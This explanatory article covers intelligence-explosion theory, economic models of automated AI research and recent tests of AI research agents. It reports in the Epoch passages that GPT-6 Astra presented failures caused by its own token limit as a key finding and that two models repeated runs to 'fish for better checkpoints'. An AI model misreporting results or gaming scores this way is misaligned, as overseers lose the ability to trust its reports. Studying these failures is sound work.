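# Intelligence explosions: how automated AI research could produce a sudden jump, and whether the public would notice

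## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems doing the research that improves AI. It would compress years of progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its name, along with an argument that fits into four lines:

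1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, until human intelligence lay far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Writers who quote the passage often omit that condition. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes both the condition and Good's forecast that such a machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century.

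The argument depends most on its fourth line. Almost everyone would agree that designing machines takes thought, but that alone yields only one better machine, and an explosion needs a long series of them. Machines would have to become better designers each time they became more intelligent, and by a margin that did not shrink. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought it was the most promising part of the argument to attack, and showed how it might fail. Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed. With a steady 10% gain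 per generation, it would increase more than tenfold in 25 generations.

Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. By his account, Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was fairly small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replied that one case from the dawn of computing, when easy discoveries remained, is no evidence about what happens after many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad expects good ideas in AI to become harder to find, as they have in drug development and farming. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the process must continue indefinitely, but Chalmers's claim was more limited. He needed the thesis to hold only for one class of systems and a limited number of generations, as long as those were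 enough to leave humans far behind. How long the returns hold up has to be measured rather than deduced.

The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers showed that any ability is enough if systems with more of it are better at making systems with still more of it, and he suggested programming. In the 2020s debate, the relevant ability is skill at AI research.

### How a company builds an AI system

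Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Companies set these numbers through training rather than by hand. Training requires compute, which means both the computing hardware and the processing it carries out.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The company feeds the network a huge amount of text, and the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each error, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the network's numbers to improve later predictions. The next stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into something useful. The company trains the model on examples of good answers and on math or programming problems where a computer can check the result, reinforcing whatever led to a correct one.

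Researchers run experiments before and between these stages. A full training run is too expensive to use on an untested idea, so they try ideas on small models first and carry over the ones that work. Experiments, training and use of the finished systems all draw on the same supply of chips.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) divides the work of building Claude models into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and monitoring the training. Research means choosing which experiments to run, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Automating AI research means shifting both kinds of work, in part or in full, from people to AI systems.

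Releasing a model to the public is the last step, and by then the company's own staff may have been using it for some time. A company's use of an AI system for its own work, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. *When AI Builds AI* (Helen Toner, Kendrea Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common, and that researchers at the leading companies often begin using new models in their work before the public can. The report draws on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society.

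### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three ways AI can improve its successors. It can write better AI software, which here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, data and training methods. It can design better chips. With robots, it can also build more chips. Each of these leads to better AI, which then does the same work better. The time one cycle takes, called the generation time, differs a great deal between the three.

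| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to fit new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips | About 65% |
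| Chip production | Building, supplying and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

The percentages are rough judgements about what would happen once AI had taken over all the work in a loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Loops with longer delays have higher percentages. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, while twice as much research may not produce twice as many advances.

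Software, though, improves fastest. If a round of chip improvement takes a year and a round of software improvement takes three months, software completes four rounds before the first better chips arrive. Improvements to post-training can come even faster because they don't require a new pretraining run. Software research is also the work that AI companies can automate soonest, because it all happens on computers, and the companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to train AI on them. Much of chip research, by contrast, depends on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass on to apprentices.

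A software intelligence explosion is the kind that could come most suddenly. Only better algorithms, data and training methods would drive it, while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. If the software feedback loop were too weak, a slower explosion could still follow once AI had also taken over chip design, or the whole production chain, including mining.

The software loop is the fastest and also the hardest to see from outside. Making many more chips requires construction sites, power supplies and orders for machinery. Making better chips involves suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Both require many people outside the AI company, some of whom would notice. The software loop can run on chips that one company already operates, using models that only its own staff have seen. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could happen in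 secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world.

### AI that helps, AI that speeds things up, and a speed-up that feeds itself

People who argue about intelligence explosions often conflate three claims. The most modest is that AI helps to build AI, which is already true. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop in such figures. Others, as Toner and colleagues report, compare AI tools to modern programming languages, which replaced machine code and made programmers faster without causing an intelligence explosion.

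Counting code is not enough to show that AI speeds up progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the overall speedup, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work in a research project instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the project runs ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the automated part will make it faster.

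An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires faster research to produce AI good enough to speed up research again. If automation made progress ten times faster but there were no further speed-up, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. That is dramatic enough to count as an intelligence explosion in a looser sense, but the pace would stay constant. With feedback, the next year's worth would take less than five weeks, and the one after that even less. This happens only if the gains from extra research outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, a condition that researchers write as r above 1. Otherwise the initial burst fades. Toner and colleagues describe one such "fizzle", in which capabilities level off even as AI takes over more and more of the research.

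The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes some of the confusion because it is used in two ways. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. This applies whether people do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether progress explodes or fades. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says it has not reached that point. Ord's definition is more useful because it leaves the speed of progress open, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has already begun.

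### From Good to the economists

Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea back before Good to Turing, who argued in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human powers. He also cited an earlier version by Good himself, from 1959. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a calculation. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. On paper, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's idea, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

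Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, published a version of Solomonoff's calculation in 1996 and later dropped it. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, and their exchange makes up much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Chalmers had meanwhile brought the argument to academic philosophers, who had largely ignored it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the central question as one about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI system can improve by using its gains to improve itself.

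The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The speed at which intelligence grows equals the design effort, weighted by quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further step demands. In Thorstad's summary, Bostrom's model has intelligence double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approach infinity at 18. Thorstad finds the fraction clear but the evidence thin, because Bostrom names plausible ways to improve an early system quickly without giving much reason to think that such improvements would stay easy for long enough.

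The economic models of the past decade mostly track the efficiency of AI software instead of intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. Several of them start from a growth theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which new ideas get harder to find and additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The newer models add AI systems to the research staff. As the software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The approach has moved the debate from definitions to quantities that companies and outside researchers can try to estimate.

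*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) concluded that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably getting close. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter wrote the paper with colleagues including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

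## How many researchers AI could add, and what AI does in research now

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could do everything an expert AI researcher does, one leading company could run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers on the chips it already has. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the company could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, far more than the thousands that the leading companies employ today.

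The calculation counts tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one. A model produces tokens one at a time, whether it is reasoning, writing code or typing commands into a computer, so their number is a rough measure of how much work it does. Chan and colleagues divide the tokens that a company can generate in a day by the tokens that a day of research takes:

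10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

OpenAI alone could generate the 10 trillion tokens with the compute it uses to run finished models. The 500,000 tokens are how much models wrote on average when they worked for up to eight hours on an AI research benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Chan and colleagues allow for the 500,000 figure being about ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

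They also assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. If such systems cost ten times more, the same chips could run only a tenth as many:

| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers at today's running costs | Researchers at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 20 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 2 million |
| 5 million | 2 million | 200,000 |

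### How well the numbers hold up

The figure of 10 trillion tokens includes all the capacity that now serves OpenAI's customers. If the company moved all of it to research, it would have nothing left to sell, and its automated researchers would still need other chips for their experiments. But capacity is growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

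The figure of 500,000 tokens is much less certain. It measures how much a model writes in a working day, which may differ greatly from how much it gets done. OpenAI's spending suggests that the figure is too low, at least for today's systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Most of this goes to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that price, 500,000 tokens cost $20, so $600 would buy 30 researcher-days.

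Some of the $600 pays for text that the agents read rather than write, so the true number is below 30. But OpenAI does not claim that its typical researcher now has close to 30 extra colleagues. With current agents, a useful day of research probably takes several million tokens, so the workforce would be closer to 2 million than to 20 million.

High running costs would further reduce the number of automated researchers. If a researcher-day takes 5 million tokens, expert-level systems cost ten times as much to run as today's, and the company keeps nine-tenths of its capacity for customers, it could run 20,000 automated researchers. For a company with 5,000 human researchers, this would be a fivefold increase in staff, which is large but not unheard of for a fast-growing firm. Under the central estimate, the same staff would grow by a factor of about 4,000.

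The high cost of early systems would probably delay the large AI workforce rather than prevent it, because costs have been falling quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. Even at the slowest rate, a tenfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about a year. In November, Artificial Analysis found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis general index, at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

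The same trend would keep adding AI researchers after full automation. At the rates Chan and colleagues cite, a fixed budget could pay for 100 times as many after eight months to just over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

Estimates of this kind are a much better guide to how many AI agents could run than to how many would be experts. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide. But this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models, which a company would not choose for its hardest research.

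### More workers, faster workers and better workers

Dividing total tokens by tokens per researcher treats all research labour as interchangeable. The same 10 trillion tokens could come from 20 million AI researchers working at human speed or from 2 million working ten times as fast. At 500,000 tokens per eight-hour day, human speed is about 17 tokens a second. A system that produced 170 tokens a second would finish the day's work in 48 minutes.

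Those two workforces would achieve different things. A project might have ten steps, each of which takes a day at human speed and depends on the result of the step before. Twenty million researchers working at that speed would need ten days, the same as one researcher. A single researcher working ten times as fast could finish in one day.

Researchers who think faster still have to wait for experiments. Some calculations in a training run cannot start until earlier ones have finished. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes something else, such as faster chips. A larger workforce helps most when there are many independent ideas to try, while a faster one helps most when getting from one result to the next takes many successive steps of reasoning or coding.

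Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Most of a great researcher's advantage may lie in choosing an idea that the others would have missed. The estimated 20 million AI systems could therefore be worth far less than 20 million human researchers if their judgement fell slightly short of an expert's, or far more if they were better than any human expert.

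The most detailed case against measuring research capacity by the number of researchers alone is in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by an economist at the research group Epoch AI. It starts by comparing research with manufacturing. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can repeat what it already does. But a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results.

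Economic models of research already allow for some duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers can less than double the pace of progress. But they assume that every doubling raises the pace by the same proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that this proportion is 40%. Going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million takes about 12 doublings, which would make progress nearly 57 times faster. After another 12 doublings, progress would be more than 3,000 times faster than with 5,000 researchers, and in these models the pace has no upper limit.

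Trammell thinks this is implausible. For example, he argues, a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers joined the staff. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and argues that the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools that let them work in parallel. In AI, one example is software that coordinates teams of agents so that one project can make good use of more compute.

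The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of researchers, the standard models still hold. If it falls behind that supply but still improves faster than technology in general, progress can explode, though more slowly. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

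AI researchers would have some advantages over people in working together. New copies of a model can start with everything the existing copies know, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies might eventually be able to build AI teams that are more varied than human ones, but today's are much less varied.

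Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to forecasting one, and especially its timing, from the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that economists have tested such models mostly against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not apply to extremely large amounts of labour. There must be a ceiling on parallel work at any given time, but nobody knows how high it is for AI research. Trammell proposes to find out by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

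### What AI does in research now

The workforce estimate describes systems that do not exist yet. Current systems are strongest when a person has already chosen the goal and a way to score the result. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up this much.

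Agents have also carried out a whole research project. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the performance gap between training the stronger model on the weak model's answers and training it on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, designing all the experiments themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Part of the agents' success came from the amount of labour. They worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, at a cost of about $18,000, or a little over $22 an hour.

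Choosing what to do next is harder for AI models. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

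These percentages show that the models are improving, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers did badly. On another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the two sets of moments are typical, a model with these scores would beat the researchers more than half the time only if the researchers did badly in over two-thirds of their decisions.

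OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. This figure counts the time agents spend running, so it does not mean that the company has gained the output of three extra researchers for each one it employs.

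OpenAI's agents also do different work from the researchers they assist. They write code, help fix technical problems and monitor training runs, but do very little high-level planning. Several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. But over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required someone to step in at least once. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company's larger supply of compute may have contributed as much as its agents did.

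Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, where it had no product to promote and knew what good results looked like. Its staff graded the output as they would a colleague's. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failing mark, because an employer would reject or revise each of those pieces.

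In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. The models doing the research could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and Epoch has already handed part of its basic chart-making to AI.

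Epoch ran the test again in November on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Epoch has also tested whether AI can invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given 3,000 hours of AI chip time to match the gains from a technique in a recent human paper they had never seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better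 checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

This is one task, and better models have come out since. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. But if misleading reports mean that people have to check every result, the number of checkers limits how many AI researchers a company can use.

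### What the share of code shows

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines added to its main codebase. If anything, this understates how much of the coding Claude does, since it leaves out scripts and experimental code, and other automatic tools produced some of the lines Claude didn't write. The figure is strong evidence that Anthropic's engineers now hand over most of their programming and that the results are good enough for the company to use.

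AI's share of the code is a much weaker guide to how much more research gets done. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day, and AI then adds 400 lines of useful but minor tools. AI's share is now 80%, but the team's main work is going no faster. Something like this is happening at Anthropic, alongside real gains. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic offers them as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they shouldn't be counted as four years of saved labour.

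The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The share of code that AI writes measures only part of the first. At Anthropic, Claude writes so much of the code that human review has already become a bottleneck.

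Surveys come closer to measuring output, but they rely on people's impressions. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation organisation METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

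Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never learned to choose good problems. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that people who only set directions could each steer far more of this work. How far this has gone depends on how much of the work AI can finish without close supervision. Chan and colleagues note that this share rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

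## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

A large automated workforce would make AI research faster, but whether research then kept getting faster would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Chan and colleagues weigh the two effects with an equation from Charles Jones's growth theory:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, meaning how much AI capability a fixed amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, the combined work of humans and AI measured in human-researcher equivalents. This version of the equation leaves out compute and data.

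The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41%, because some researchers repeat what others are doing. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect.

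The contest between the two is easier to see in the growth rate, which is the percentage by which software improves each month. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed staff, E stays the same and the growth rate falls as software improves. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by adding researchers and chips every year.

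After full automation, a company no longer has to hire to increase E. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and the feedback loop fades, although software still gets better. Researchers usually compare the two with the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

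If the ratio is r, a company needs 2^(1/r) times as much research labour to keep the same growth rate after software quality doubles. That means 41% more labour if r is 2, and four times as much if r is 0.5. Under full automation, doubling software quality also doubles the research labour, which is more than enough if r is 2 but only half of what is needed if r is 0.5.

The step E = kA is exact only if all the improvements reduce the compute needed to run AI systems. Some improvements instead let a company train a more capable system with the same compute, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. To account for these, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

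Here r always means λ/β. Ord's paper uses r for 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the equation for dA/dt under full automation. Both quantities pass 1 where λ equals β, but their values can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's quantity is 1.3.

### Estimates from past research

A field's history gives a way to measure r. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growing research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r is 2.

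Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by counting each area's papers in a large database of academic work. They measured software quality using earlier estimates of how fast each area had progressed. They then calculated which values of λ and β would fit both trends.

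The central estimates of r for the three areas are all above 1, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. But these estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two areas are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so they include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

The intervals are wide partly because the data contain only a single average rate of software progress for each area, rather than a yearly record of quality. Counting papers also misses ideas that come from other areas. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research.

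Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, compute grew about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, to match its estimated share of research spending, and got an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The true value could be higher, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academic researchers, whose numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly.

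An earlier analysis, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was more confident. They compared software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies that r is above 1. They think the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

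The two analyses support each other less than they seem to. Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers follow the approach of earlier work, so both analyses would be wrong in the same direction if the number of people publishing in a field were a poor measure of research effort. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance to an accelerating software loop, which fits this evidence better than a confident answer either way.

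### How fast the loop would run

If r is above 1, the next question is how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39.

Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. The next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After 8.5 doublings, software would improve ten times as fast as it does today. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which would take about 17 months and make the software about 500 times as efficient.

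The same series of ever-shorter doublings would reach infinity after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this would really happen. Something outside the model, such as a physical limit or the time that training takes, would have to slow progress before then. The example is conservative in one respect, though, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate speed-up from adding a very large AI workforce.

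Its least plausible number is the λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast, as if they avoided all duplication and also made one another more productive. In the theory behind the equation, λ is usually 1 or less. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to measure λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

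The timetable depends on both the ratio and the exponents, as the same calculation shows with other values:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | Never |

With r held at 1.39, lowering λ to 1 delays the tenfold speed-up by only about six months. If λ is 0.5, so that extra researchers duplicate much more of one another's work, the speed-up takes over three and a half years. Progress would still accelerate, but governments and competitors would have much longer to react.

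In the last row, λ falls to 1 while β stays at 1.01, and progress no longer accelerates but continues at almost the same pace as before. Lowering only λ is a less natural correction than lowering both exponents, because the original values came from fitting them together to the same history. But it shows how much the 17-month result depends on a value of λ that few economists would accept. The 23-month figure is a better starting point, if r really is about 1.39.

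### Why r could be higher or lower

The most serious doubt about r comes from the rapid growth of compute during the years the data cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, give large gains only when a company trains models with a lot of compute. If some of the past gains depended on a growing supply of chips, the estimates include progress that researchers could not repeat with a fixed supply. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower in a software intelligence explosion than in the historical data.

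Companies may also have found methods that suit large amounts of compute because they were looking for such methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a company has little reason to develop algorithms for a scale it will not use. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for improvements that work at the existing scale. Nobody knows how many they would find, since they have had little reason to try.

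Another problem is that existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a system to a given level. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how little compute it takes to run a trained system. The two kinds of efficiency may improve at different rates, and one may run into diminishing returns sooner, so a proper estimate would include both.

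Most estimates also leave out progress after pretraining, such as better post-training and better software for using tools. Including this progress would raise r, as would counting the full value of more intelligent researchers. However, Ho and Whitfill point out that measuring progress in intelligence rather than efficiency would probably make past progress look slower, which would lower r.

These errors would not necessarily cancel out, and r could change during an explosion. Chan and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 eventually because computing has physical limits, but it is unclear how much progress is possible before then. If r began at 1.39 and fell below 1 after four doublings, software would have become 16 times as efficient and the pace would have roughly tripled. That would be a large jump, but much smaller than the one in the 17-month example.

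### Testing the loop as it runs today

All of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) argues from current data that today's feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does so well, and that large increases in what AI produces bring sharply diminishing returns. Meanwhile, AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

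In the growth equation, a rise in E may only offset the effect of β, so AI could be doing an enormous amount of useful research while progress continued at the same rate as before. But this alone doesn't establish how large the shortfall is, and Naam himself warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data are needed.

His graph of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, the group behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate even if the company adds no staff or compute. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software intelligence explosion. The test doesn't require full automation, so researchers can apply it to today's systems.

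The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The value of r is the same λ/β as before. The other two numbers describe how a more efficient AI system leads to more research. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation, doubling software quality doubles research labour, which implies that these two numbers multiply to exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure them instead.

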